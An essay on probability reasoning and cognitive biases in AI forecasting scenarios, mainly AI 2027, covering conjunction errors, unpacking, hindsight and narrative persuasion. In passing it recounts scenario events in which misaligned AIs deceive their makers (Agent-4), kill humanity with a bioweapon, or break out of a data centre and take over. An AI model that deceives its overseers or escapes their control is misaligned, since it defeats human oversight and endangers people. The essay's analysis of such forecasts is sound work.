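Many different stories can lead to the same outcome. If no two of them can both happen, the outcome's probability is the sum of their probabilities. A detailed story in which humans lose control of AI might have a probability of one in 100,000. If 20,000 other stories of about the same probability end the same way, the chance of losing control is about 20%.

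Kokotajlo can therefore call the chance of his exact story extremely small and still worry about how it ends. Lifland said on AXRP that the team tried to choose what was most likely on the big questions, such as misalignment and government involvement, and then filled in details it knew were individually unlikely. In the race ending, the AIs kill people with a bioweapon. Lifland thinks human extinction is "overdetermined" once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything, and the bioweapon is only the mechanism the team picked. A different mechanism would hardly change his estimate of the danger.

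Marcus applied his figure to a very specific ending, in which domesticated, human-like creatures have replaced us within a decade. To show that humans are unlikely to lose control at all, a critic needs to dispute an assumption that most routes to that outcome share. Someone who thinks that China will never steal an American model should reject *AI 2027* as written, but can still expect a race between American companies to end badly. A much stronger objection is that AI can't automate AI research, because that rules out nearly all stories of this type.

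The essay *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which adding up a long list of routes makes an event look too probable. Ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 10% chance, give a total of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the real chance of each is only 3%, the total is about 26%. The routes may also not be independent. If every route needs an AI capable of running a company, and there is a 30% chance of such an AI, the total can't exceed 30% however many routes the writer lists.

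Even if the exact story is unlikely, preparing for something like it may still be worthwhile. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares AGI with a crisis over Taiwan. Defence planners prepare for such a crisis without first agreeing on how likely it is, because the consequences would be so serious. The report recommends using forecasts to decide which scenarios to plan for instead of building plans around one predicted date. This works best if the preparations would also help in similar scenarios, because a plan that depends on one exact detail, such as a 6–4 committee vote in September 2027, is of little use.

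### Why the likeliest path is untypical

A writer who tries to keep a story probable by choosing the most likely event at every point will leave out unlikely shocks. Lifland's example of a 3% monthly chance of something extraordinary showed how leaving out one kind of shock can make a story atypical. When several kinds of shock are possible, a story that contains none of them is much less typical.

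Suppose there are five independent kinds of shock, perhaps a war, a pandemic, a financial crash, a major AI accident and an unexpected breakthrough, and each has a 3% chance of happening in any month. Over 24 months there are 5 × 24 = 120 opportunities for a shock, so the average number of shocks is 120 × 0.03 = 3.6. The chance of no shocks is 0.97¹²⁰, or about 2.6%.

| Shocks in two years | Number of different paths | Chance of each path | Chance of this many shocks |
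|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 120 | 1 in 1,250 | 9.6% |
| 2 | 7,140 | 1 in 40,000 | 18% |
| 3 | 280,840 | 1 in 1.3 million | 21% |

Four or more shocks account for the remaining 49%. The path with no shocks is the most likely single path, about 32 times as likely as any given path with exactly one shock. But there are so many paths with shocks that one of them will almost certainly happen.

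A writer who leaves shocks out of her scenario makes it smoother than the world is likely to be. If she puts a pandemic in March 2026, the story becomes more typical, but a critic can fairly ask why she chose a pandemic and why March. She has no good answer, because any other shock in any other month would have done as well. She could pick the shock and date at random and say so, but few readers would enjoy a plot decided that way. She could also write "a serious AI accident happens at some point in 2026", which is more likely to be true but gives less detail about how people would respond. Lifland described the same trade-off to AXRP, saying that vague claims are safer but specific ones give people something to examine even when they are probably wrong.

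Which story is most likely also depends on how finely the writer divides the possibilities. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that a company's AI has the goals its makers intended, and a 10% chance for each of six kinds of unintended goal. The intended goals are the most likely of the seven, but there's a 60% chance that the AI is misaligned. She will write about an aligned AI if she picks the most likely goals, but a misaligned one if she first asks whether the AI is aligned. Neither approach is wrong, so "the most likely story" isn't well defined until she specifies the possibilities she is comparing.

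### The year in the title

The same difficulty affects dates. Forecasts for AGI are usually skewed to the right, because it can't arrive before today but could arrive many decades from now or never. Here is an invented forecast that someone might have made in April 2025.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives then | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2025–2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 13% | 21% |
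| 2028 | 11% | 32% |
| 2029 | 9% | 41% |
| 2030 | 7% | 48% |
| 2031 | 6% | 54% |
| 2032–2040 | 24% | 78% |
| Later or never | 22% | n/a |

The modal year is 2027 and the median year is 2031. The forecaster thinks there is a 79% chance that 2027 will end without AGI. If she became much more doubtful about the 2030s and moved most of that 24% into the last row, her modal year would stay the same. So the mode gives very little information about how long the wait might be.

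The dispute over the title *AI 2027* is about whether the title should use the mode, the single most likely year. A dated story has to happen in some year, and the mode is a defensible choice if readers know that's what it is. An early year can also make sense as a warning. But readers easily mistake a year in a title for a median, and Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 at publication. Alexander was open about this and gave *Introducing AI 2027* the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", though the scenario's own title had no such qualification.

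Kokotajlo and colleagues added the clarification to the site on 22 November 2025, nearly eight months after publication, and the confusion continued. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner reported a change in the team's forecasts under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The article mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines, but readers who saw only the headline would have missed that.

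The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complaining that several newspapers had compared its old mode with newer medians or with the output of its new model. These comparisons do exaggerate the change. Going from a mode of 2027 to Kokotajlo's January 2026 median of December 2030 looks like a slip of more than three years, but his median had moved by about two and a half. The team also accepted some of the blame, since it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. That seems fair, because although anyone who looked could find the information, the title *AI 2027* reached many more people than the explanations did.

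### Do surprises mostly cause delays?

Many people suspect that the events in a story like *AI 2027* will happen later than it predicts, even if its author picks sensible dates. They are thinking of the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Marcus argues similarly that a delay in any one step delays every step after it.

Arithmetic supports him when a writer gets a date by adding up the most likely duration of every step. Suppose a project has five steps, each with a 60% chance of taking four months and a 40% chance of taking twelve. Adding up the most likely durations gives 20 months, but the chance that all five steps take four months is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. On average, two steps are slow and the project takes 36 months, which is also the median and the most likely total. The schedule is too short because a step can overrun by far more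 than it can finish early.

The history of AI forecasts doesn't show that surprises always push dates back, though. Marcus cites promises from 2012 of driverless cars for everyone by 2017, and later promises that AI would soon stop making things up. Those promises did fail, but he chose them for that reason. Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted to earlier dates for AGI. Between surveys of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, the median year for machines to outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Sarma and colleagues warn that changing the wording of such questions can move the answers by ten to fifteen years, so the exact dates aren't very reliable. But if the experts had mostly expected such advances too early, their estimates should have moved later.

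Lifland and Kokotajlo had also revised their forecasts before they published the scenario. According to AI Futures Project, Lifland's median year for AGI moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, partly because he had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Kokotajlo's median moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 (a figure the team inferred from an old forecast) to 2027 by the end of 2022. Two events in his 2021 story, AI mastering Diplomacy and American controls on chip exports to China, also happened earlier than he had written.

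Both men's medians have moved later since publication, as one would expect from the delay argument. But a median can move later even without an unexpected setback. If the invented forecaster reaches the end of 2027 without AGI and learns nothing else, she must cross out the first two rows of her table, which moves her median from 2031 to a later date.

These revisions aren't quite comparable to project delays, because an expert who expected AGI in 2060 had usually not added up a list of steps. She may have overestimated how much research was needed while a colleague who did add up the steps underestimated the delays. How much delay to add therefore depends on how a date was estimated. Kokotajlo's 2027 began as his overall median, which should already have allowed for setbacks, so adding several years because projects run late would count some of the same delays twice. The objection that projects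 run late is stronger against the months after March 2027 in the story, where one breakthrough follows another and hardly anything delays OpenBrain.

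## Experiments on detail, plausibility and imagination

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems, many designed to elicit it.

### Forecasters in Istanbul

The test closest to scenario forecasting took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the superpowers would completely suspend relations, both in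 1983. Both groups used a nine-point scale, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

The forecasters also answered a question about oil. In April of that year, 245 students at the University of British Columbia had answered similar questions, including one about a flood. The table gives the geometric mean of each group's estimates, which very high answers distort less than they do an ordinary average.

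| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Judges | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

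The forecasters rated the invasion and the diplomatic break together as more than three times as likely as the break alone, even though every future with both events includes the break. The oil question produced a smaller gap, and Tversky and Kahneman suspected this was because a large fall in consumption makes people think of high prices anyway. If they are right, a scenario changes readers' judgments most when it gives them a cause they wouldn't have thought of.

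Each forecaster saw only one version of the question. Nobody could therefore have taken "suspend relations" to mean "suspend relations without an invasion", as the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out. But it also means that no individual forecaster contradicted herself. The two averages can't both be right, and the experiment can't tell us which is wrong. Perhaps the forecasters who read about Poland were carried away by the story. Or perhaps the others had overlooked the most likely route to a diplomatic break and gave too low a number. (Neither event happened in 1983, but that is what one would expect at either probability.)

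If the forecasters had overlooked Poland, mentioning it helped them in the way Kahn and Wack wanted scenarios to help, and gave them good reason to think a diplomatic break from any cause was more likely.

### Why a cause makes a story more believable

Tversky and Kahneman's main explanation is representativeness, which means judging how likely something is by how well it fits one's picture of a person or situation. Their best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. When they asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second.

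Another 88 students ranked how closely Linda resembled the typical member of various groups, and 85% placed feminist bank tellers between feminists and bank tellers. That is a sensible ranking by resemblance, but the students who were asked about probability seem to have judged resemblance instead. When the psychologists removed the description and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the probabilities correctly.

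Experts made this error too. In one study, 103 doctors ranked a patient's possible symptoms by how likely they were. One problem described a woman with a blood clot in her lung, which typically causes shortness of breath but very rarely partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked a typical and an unusual symptom together as more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

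A causal link can have the same effect without a personality sketch. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students that researchers had picked a Mr. F at random from a health survey of adult men. 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. For another 90 students, the man over 55 was a different randomly chosen person, Mr. G, and 29% made the same error. Each fact was as probable as before, but Mr. G's age couldn't explain Mr. F's heart attack.

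Adding a motive can make an event seem more likely, just as adding a cause can. In one experiment, 171 students read about Mr. P, a mild-mannered importer with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation. They ranked several possible findings by likelihood. For half the students, one finding was that he "killed one of his employees"; for the other half, it also included the motive "to prevent him from talking to the police". Only 23% ranked the killing without a motive as more likely than Mr. P being a drug addict, but 50% did so when the motive was included. He could have killed the employee for many other reasons, so adding the motive can only have made the claim less probable. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive increases an event's apparent likelihood most when it is reasonable and fairly likely in itself but doesn't come to mind immediately.

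They thought that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than to judge the chance of getting both. Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion of Poland a 1% chance and thinks that a diplomatic break would follow 40% of the time. The chance of both is 0.4%, but she can feel confident about the 40%, and that may raise her answer. In a percentage version of the heart attack problem, students who made the error estimated on average that 45% of men were both over 55 and had suffered a heart attack. A separate group put the rate of heart attacks among men over 55 at 59%. The first figure is lower, so the students weren't simply estimating the rate among men over 55, though thinking about that rate may have raised their answers.

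This is a problem for scenario writers because a good scenario gives a cause for nearly every event. In *AI 2027*, for example, the theft of Agent-2 helps explain the close race. If the Istanbul result applies to scenarios, each such cause makes the next event more believable but the whole story less probable.

Tversky and Kahneman similarly concluded that scenarios in general are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but that relying on them to estimate probabilities "can be highly misleading". Besides the conjunction fallacy, they worried that scenarios favour outcomes reached by one series of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that could happen in many unlikely ways. For example, a careful plan's success is easy to tell as a single story, even if there are many ways it could fail. Scenarios likewise favour an uninterrupted AI takeoff over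 a delayed one, because the delay could have many different causes.

### The dispute over wording

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer became the best-known critic of this research. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) disputed both the list of supposed errors and the mental shortcuts that Tversky and Kahneman used to explain them. He and other critics object that the experiments may test how people interpret language more than how they reason. When the options are "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller", it's natural to assume that the plain bank teller isn't a feminist. "Probable" can also mean something like "plausible" in everyday speech.

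Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated some of this. They asked 119 students to rate each statement about Linda separately on a nine-point scale, so that neither had to exclude the other, and 82% still made the error of rating the feminist bank teller as more likely than the bank teller. When the plain statement read "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of 75 students made the error. When another 60 students chose which statement to bet on, 56% bet on the feminist bank teller. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, the error rate on the rating scale fell to 36%.

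They also ran an experiment that didn't use the words "probable" or "and". In it, 260 students chose a sequence of colours to bet on, with a $25 prize if it appeared somewhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but it has a larger share of green, so it looks more like what the die should produce. Among the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence.

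So wording explains some of the errors, but not the Istanbul result, because no forecaster there had a second statement to compare with the first. The critics have a stronger case against treating 85% as a measure of how often people reason badly. Tversky and Kahneman themselves warned that they had built their problems to produce errors and hadn't measured how common such errors are.

Both sides agree that people make the error much less often when they are asked for numbers of cases. In the health survey problem, 65% of 147 students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had suffered a heart attack than for men who had suffered a heart attack. When the survey covered 100 men and the question was "how many", only 25% of 117 students made the error. When the question also asked how many of the men were over 55, 11% of 360 students did. Tversky and Kahneman thought this was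 because picturing individual cases makes it obvious that one group lies inside the other, while critics think the new wording removes an ambiguity.

A reader could try this on *AI 2027* by imagining 100 ways the next few years might go, then counting how many have China stealing the leading American model, and how many have China stealing it and ending up only two months behind. Someone who answers 30 for the first count will find it hard to answer 40 for the second. But the method may work less well here than in the health survey, because there is no real group of 100 futures to picture.

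### Spelling out the possibilities

A writer can also make an outcome seem more likely by listing the ways it could happen, which is called the unpacking effect. Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler built a theory around it in *Support Theory* (1994), proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident" covers the same deaths as "death due to an accident", but people usually give the longer description a higher probability.

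In support theory, each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

support for A / (support for A + support for B)

Suppose a reader compares "humans lose control of AI by 2040" with "humans keep control", and her support for them is 2 and 8 (invented numbers). She gives loss of control a probability of 2 / (2 + 8) = 20%. Then someone spells out loss of control as happening "through a coup using AI, through a war run by AIs, by gradually handing over every decision, or in some other way". If her support for it rises to 4, the probability she gives it rises to 4 / (4 + 8), or about 33%.

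The question could instead leave the bad outcome as it was and spell out the good one: "humans keep control because progress stalls, because governments slow it down, because the safety research works, or for some other reason". If support for keeping control rises from 8 to 12, the chance of losing it falls to 2 / (2 + 12), or about 14%. The reader has given three answers to the same question without learning anything new about AI, unless one of the lists reminded her of something.

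An unpacked list can remind people of real possibilities, so the person who answers 33% hasn't necessarily broken any rule of probability, and she may be closer to the truth than when she answered 20%. But unpacking can mislead when a writer spells out only one side. A collection with four detailed disasters and a single ending called "things go fine" would probably make disaster seem more likely than a collection with four detailed good endings and a single ending called "things go badly", even if both writers held the same views.

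*Support Theory* also reports that this inconsistency is weaker when people judge frequencies than when they judge probabilities. Asking how many of 100 imagined futures include an event might therefore reduce unpacking effects as well as conjunction errors.

### Imagining an outcome and explaining it

The simulation heuristic is the tendency to judge an event more likely because it is easy to imagine. It resembles the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily they can remember examples. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, students given a minute listed an average of 6.4 seven-letter words ending in "-ing" but only 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter, even though every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" there. Other students guessed that four pages of a novel would contain about 13 of the "-ing" words and about 5 with "n" in sixth place.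 The simulation heuristic applies to futures that people have to construct, for which they may have no examples to remember.

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether picturing an event is enough to make people more likely to expect it, without working out what would cause it. The first of his two experiments took place before the American presidential election of 1976, with 97 students. Those who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning were more likely to predict that he would win, and those who had imagined Gerald Ford winning were more likely to predict a Ford victory.

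In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter extended the finding to people's own lives. They asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime, and both groups came to believe more strongly that the event they had imagined could happen to them. Imagining an event also affected whether people later complied with requests.

Explaining an outcome has a similar effect. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an early study in which people read the case history of a psychiatric patient and then explained why the patient might later have killed himself or given money to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical but still rated it more likely afterwards. In another study, people who had explained a theory about society remained more confident in it a week later.

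Koehler reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that people who explain a possibility temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. This assumption changes what evidence they look for and how they interpret it, and leads them to neglect the alternatives. According to Koehler, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it. That would include writing the history of 2027 as though it had already happened.

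Hirt and Markman's first experiment shows how strong the effect can be. They gave 307 students information about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. The information showed no relationship between taking risks and doing the job well. Students who explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters then estimated the correlation at 0.65 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Those who explained why risk-takers might be worse estimated −0.17, and those who explained nothing estimated 0.32. Confidence in these estimates hardly differed between groups, so the students who gave explanations seem not to have noticed that doing so had changed their minds.

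The participants in these experiments did the imagining or explaining themselves, so they resemble people who write a scenario more than people who read one. Kokotajlo's median moved a year later during the long work on *AI 2027*, although that work might be expected to make the writers surer of the date. The median might have moved further without the scenario.

### Explaining a rival outcome

Hirt and Markman mainly wanted to learn how to undo the effect. Early in the 1993 baseball season, they recruited 115 people who followed the sport for their third experiment. Everyone read about the seven teams in one division. Most participants then imagined that the Montreal Expos had won the division and wrote down why, and some of them then did the same for another team.

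| Task | Average chance given to the Expos |
|---|---:|
| No explanation | 46% |
| Explain an Expos win | 69% |
| Explain the Expos, then the Cardinals | 45% |
| Explain the Expos, then the Cubs | 51% |
| Explain the Expos, then a team of one's choice | 45% |
| Explain the Expos, then the Marlins | 64% |

Explaining an Expos win raised people's estimates of the team's chances by 23 percentage points, and also explaining a win by a plausible rival removed most or all of the increase. Explaining a win by the Marlins, a new team that nobody expected to win, made little difference. The groups were small, at about 19 people each, but the gap is large. Among those who explained only an Expos win, people who knew more about baseball gave the team lower chances, so knowledge may offer some protection.

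Applying this to scenarios seems reasonable, though it means extrapolating from baseball. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* gives readers an alternative to extinction, but takeoff starts in March 2027 in both endings. A reader might therefore finish less certain that AI will kill everyone but just as certain that takeoff will begin in 2027. CFG's scenarios seem better suited to correcting this, because one of them, Plateau, describes a future in which progress slows.

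In another of Hirt and Markman's experiments, 548 students read about two fictional high school football teams, and some explained both a narrow win and a convincing win for the same team. What these students remembered of the information still favoured that team, but they no longer rated it more likely to win than did students who had explained nothing. Merely considering a second version may have reminded them that the result was open. If so, even two endings with the same takeoff date could make readers less sure of the date.

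The baseball result also suggests that an unconvincing alternative is of little use. A writer who wants to counter her own story about 2027 needs to make the slow future as believable as the fast one. Like the Marlins example, a token paragraph in which AI research simply stops would probably have little effect.

### Absorption in a story

Most of the experiments above used a few sentences of text, while a scenario can take an hour or more to read. In 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock studied the persuasive effect of longer stories, using the idea of "transportation" into a narrative world. A transported reader is mentally and emotionally absorbed in the story and may picture it vividly. Green and Brock theorized that such readers apply beliefs from the story to the real world.

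In a later study, *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man attending a reunion of his college fraternity. The more absorbed they were, the more realistic they found the story. This is only a correlation, so absorption may have made the story seem realistic, or its realism may have drawn readers in. In a review chapter, Green and Appel (2024) write that stories change people "at least temporarily", which doesn't rule out the effect fading.

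If absorption increases belief, Alexander's rewriting may have made *AI 2027* more convincing without making the forecast any better. The comparison with the fraternity story is loose, however, because *AI 2027* mostly follows a company and its models and gives readers few people to care about.

### From these experiments to readers of AI scenarios

None of these experiments used an AI scenario, so applying their results to readers of *AI 2027* is extrapolation. The Istanbul test is the closest match because its participants judged causes and outcomes in international politics, and many of them worked with scenarios. The research on absorption is a weaker basis because it concerns stories about characters.

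AI scenarios also differ from all these materials in the evidence they offer. The sentence about Poland gave the forecasters no evidence that an invasion was coming, whereas *AI 2027* comes with trends, arguments and research supplements. Someone who expects AGI sooner after reading it may have been swayed by the storytelling or may have learned how fast computing power is growing. Asking readers for their forecasts before and after wouldn't show which had happened.

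An experiment could separate the effect of the evidence from that of the storytelling by giving one group the evidence as a plain memo, another the same evidence as a story, and a third the story plus an equally detailed rival in which progress is slow. Each group would estimate the chance of a superhuman coder by a given date, then estimate it again a month later. If the story group gave much higher chances than the memo group, the extra confidence would have come from the storytelling. The third group's estimates would show whether the remedy that worked for baseball also works for AI.

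## Stories told as if looking back from the future

Some scenario writers tell their events as history, with a narrator who already knows the outcome. In 2026, for example, the investment research firm Citrini wrote a memo about an economic crisis as though looking back from 2028.

A narrator looking back explains events differently from someone living through them. If she is describing how a company lost control of its AI in 2027, she knows which warning mattered and puts it in the first paragraph. She leaves out the warnings that came to nothing and the rival project that everyone expected to win. Her readers see a line of causes leading to the disaster and can easily conclude that it was bound to happen.

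*Prototypical prospection* argues that people imagine the future in more typical forms than they imagine the past, partly because real events limit how they can picture the past. If that is right, an invented history of 2027 will probably be tidier than a real one, because its author, unlike a historian, has no records of awkward facts to account for.

### How knowing the ending changes the odds

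Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as having been more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students estimated the chances of four possible outcomes.

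One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read that one of the outcomes had really happened, which was false for three of the groups. Everyone was supposed to judge the chances from the facts in the passage. In the version below, each group had 20 students.

| Outcome | Chance given by students told no outcome | Chance given by students told it had happened |
|---|---:|---:|
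| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurka victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Each group thought the passage pointed towards the ending it was given, but the last column adds up to 170%, so they can't all have been right. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events. Reporting an outcome raised its judged probability in all 24 cases, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

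The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.1. A writer who knows her ending may choose facts in the same way, keeping those that lead to it and cutting the rest as irrelevant.

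Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. The reported outcome still raised their estimates by 9.2 points on average, so trying to ignore it hardly helped. He suggested that people who know an outcome may reason backwards from it, which hides where events could have gone differently, much as solving a maze from the exit hides the wrong turns.

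FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists two failed replications of the experiment and one successful one, a 2021 repeat of the "ignore the outcome" test with 890 people. The figure of 10.8 points is less certain than hindsight bias itself, which researchers have found in many other settings over the past fifty years.

That figure also shouldn't be applied to readers of scenarios. Fischhoff's students believed that the reported outcome had really happened, whereas readers of *AI 2027* know that its ending hasn't. Fischhoff mentions five further experiments in which people judged possible outcomes equally likely whether they were set in the past or the future. So the past tense alone may do little harm. The writer is probably most at risk, because she has worked with her ending through several drafts and has come to treat it as settled.

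### Prospective hindsight and the premortem

Prospective hindsight means imagining that a future event has already happened and explaining why. Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington studied it in *Back to the Future* (1989). Earlier researchers had noticed that people explain past events more fully than future ones, but this could have been because past events are certain. Mitchell and her colleagues therefore varied timing and certainty separately. For instance, some people explained an event that had definitely happened, while others explained a future event they were told to treat as certain.

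People gave longer explanations, with a larger share of specific episodes, when they treated the outcome as certain. Moving the event between past and future had little effect once certainty was the same. This agrees with Fischhoff's five experiments, although those concerned probabilities rather than explanations. The time setting may still affect the type of cause people name. In *Temporal Perspective and Attributions*, participants imagined succeeding or failing in the past, present or future, and the results suggested a shift in how stable they thought the causes were.

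Management writers often claim that prospective hindsight makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. The claim spread through a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article by the psychologist Gary Klein, who credited it to Mitchell and her colleagues. But they studied the reasons people gave, including how many there were and how concrete they were, without testing whether they were correct. An imagined event has no correct answer to test them against. The 30% can at most be an increase in how much people produced, which helps only if some of the additional reasons are good.

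Klein's article recommended an exercise called the premortem. Before a project starts, its leader tells the team to imagine that it has failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then they take turns reading them out, and the leader uses them to improve the plan. Telling people that the project has failed, rather than asking what could go wrong, encourages them to look for problems instead of defending the plan. It also lets a junior employee mention a flaw without seeming disloyal.

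In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, students assessed a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than criticising it or listing its pros and cons did. That is useful when people trust their plans too much, as they often do. But the result doesn't show that the students' judgment improved, because an exercise that made people doubt good and bad plans equally would also lower their confidence. Showing that premortems prevent failures would require comparing the outcomes of finished projects that used them with those of projects that didn't.

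In both a premortem and a scenario, people assume an outcome and explain how it came about. In a premortem, a team that believes in its plan imagines that the plan failed, which works against what the team already thinks. The author of a scenario usually imagines the outcome she already expects, which is likely to make her surer of it, as it did the baseball fans who explained a win for one team. A scenario team could correct for this by holding a premortem on its own forecast. Each member would imagine that it is January 2028 and no superhuman coder exists, then write down why. The reasons might include a shortage of chips or a training method that stopped working, and any reason that several people gave independently would deserve its own branch in the scenario.

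### Futures that make good stories

In a 2002 paper on risks of human extinction, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason to distrust the feeling that a scenario is realistic. People get much of their sense of the future from films and novels, which show only entertaining futures, so they tend to overestimate how likely those futures are and neglect dull ones. Bostrom called this good-story bias. For example, humanity suddenly dying out with nobody to take its place may be more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but few people would make a film about it.

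Yudkowsky made a related complaint in a 2007 essay on generalising from fictional evidence. He had noticed that people discussing AI cited *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as though these films were past cases to learn from. A screenwriter chose those events, so they are not evidence about what real machines would do. Even someone who knows this may start from the film and adjust, though the film gives no reason to start there.

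Kokotajlo agrees with much of this. In *forecasts vs. fiction* he called most fiction dangerous to learn from. But good-story bias may still have affected his own team. After publishing *AI 2027*, they held a contest for other people's scenarios, received about 15, and judged them largely on plausibility. Kokotajlo recalled marking one down because everything in it was normal until a superintelligence suddenly broke out of its data centre and took over. He also marked down one in which a speech by the Pope leads to global governance. He may have had good technical reasons to reject the sudden takeover, but it is also close to the kind of future that Bostrom expected people to underrate, with no build-up and no chance for anybody to respond.

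Bostrom was concerned with which futures people take seriously. Plotting a story can also distort a future that deserves to be taken seriously, because it leads writers to include certain features. The table shows five of these features and how far each appears in *AI 2027*.

| Feature | Why it helps a story | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Readers can keep track of them | One American company, one Chinese company and two governments make most of the important decisions |
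| A clear villain | Conflict needs an opponent | Agent-4 deceives its makers, though its goals are an accident of training |
| Escalation | Each chapter has to matter more than the last | Every new agent is more capable, and few projects fail |
| One turning point | It concentrates the suspense | The Oversight Committee's 6–4 vote |
| A closed ending | Readers want to know how it came out | Nearly everyone dies, or humans safely keep control |

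The scenario has all five features to some degree, but a feature that suits a thriller can also be true. It has few actors partly because training the most advanced models is extremely expensive. Events escalate because the team believes AI will speed up AI research, and a reader who shares that belief should expect a similar escalation.

The small cast and the single vote look more doubtful. By December 2025 Kokotajlo no longer expected any company to lead by as much as OpenBrain does. If several companies were equally advanced, a vote inside one of them would settle much less, because the others could carry on. The plot would then need several decisions by different people in different months, which would make it harder to follow but probably more realistic.

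### Does the storytelling carry the argument?

Marcus makes the harshest version of this criticism. He calls *AI 2027* effective fiction made to look like science, and argues that it relies on narrative techniques where it should rely on forecasting. The novelist Ewan Morrison helped him identify those techniques.

A story told from the future can describe activity where the reader needs an explanation. In AI 2027, Agent-2 improves because data centres full of its copies "work day and night" producing synthetic training data, meaning examples that AIs write for other AIs to learn from. Marcus points out that this works well for mathematics, where a program can check the answers. No program can check a prediction of what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy. The description of busy data centres makes it easy to miss the question of how Agent-2 would get better at predictions like that.

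Another technique is to change the subject. Soon after Agent-3 arrives, the story moves to a briefing for the president, whose advisers agree that AGI is probably imminent. A reader who wonders how anyone built Agent-3 learns instead that important people believe in it. Marcus also notices that the language shifts from neutral and technical in the early chapters to emotional, human descriptions of the AIs in the later ones.

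His point about synthetic data seems the strongest, because it would still be a problem if the team had written the forecast as a spreadsheet. He asks too much in his wider complaint that they never explain how to build the later agents. A forecaster can reasonably predict faster chips from a trend without being able to design one, but she needs a reason to think the trend will continue, and the argument should be about whether it will.

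Marcus is more generous about the appendix on superhuman coders, which he calls thoughtful. But he says it shows at most that such a system could arrive in 2027, and that every forecaster in it allowed for a much later date. The appendix gives a range of dates reaching past 2050, but the narrative form requires a single date, and in the story Agent-3 arrives in March 2027.

He is less fair when he says that the team describes no other scenarios, since a footnote to his own essay admits that there are two endings and that he deals only with the darker one. His objection still applies to everything before the endings split.

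Kokotajlo answers critics who call the scenario science fiction by saying that his team wrote down its best guesses, with no particular lesson in mind. One of the practice games supports him a little. In it, the players' AIs invented reliable lie detectors, and the president used them to test his staff for loyalty. Many failed, and a coup and a countercoup followed. The published story has no American coup, even though one would have made an exciting chapter.

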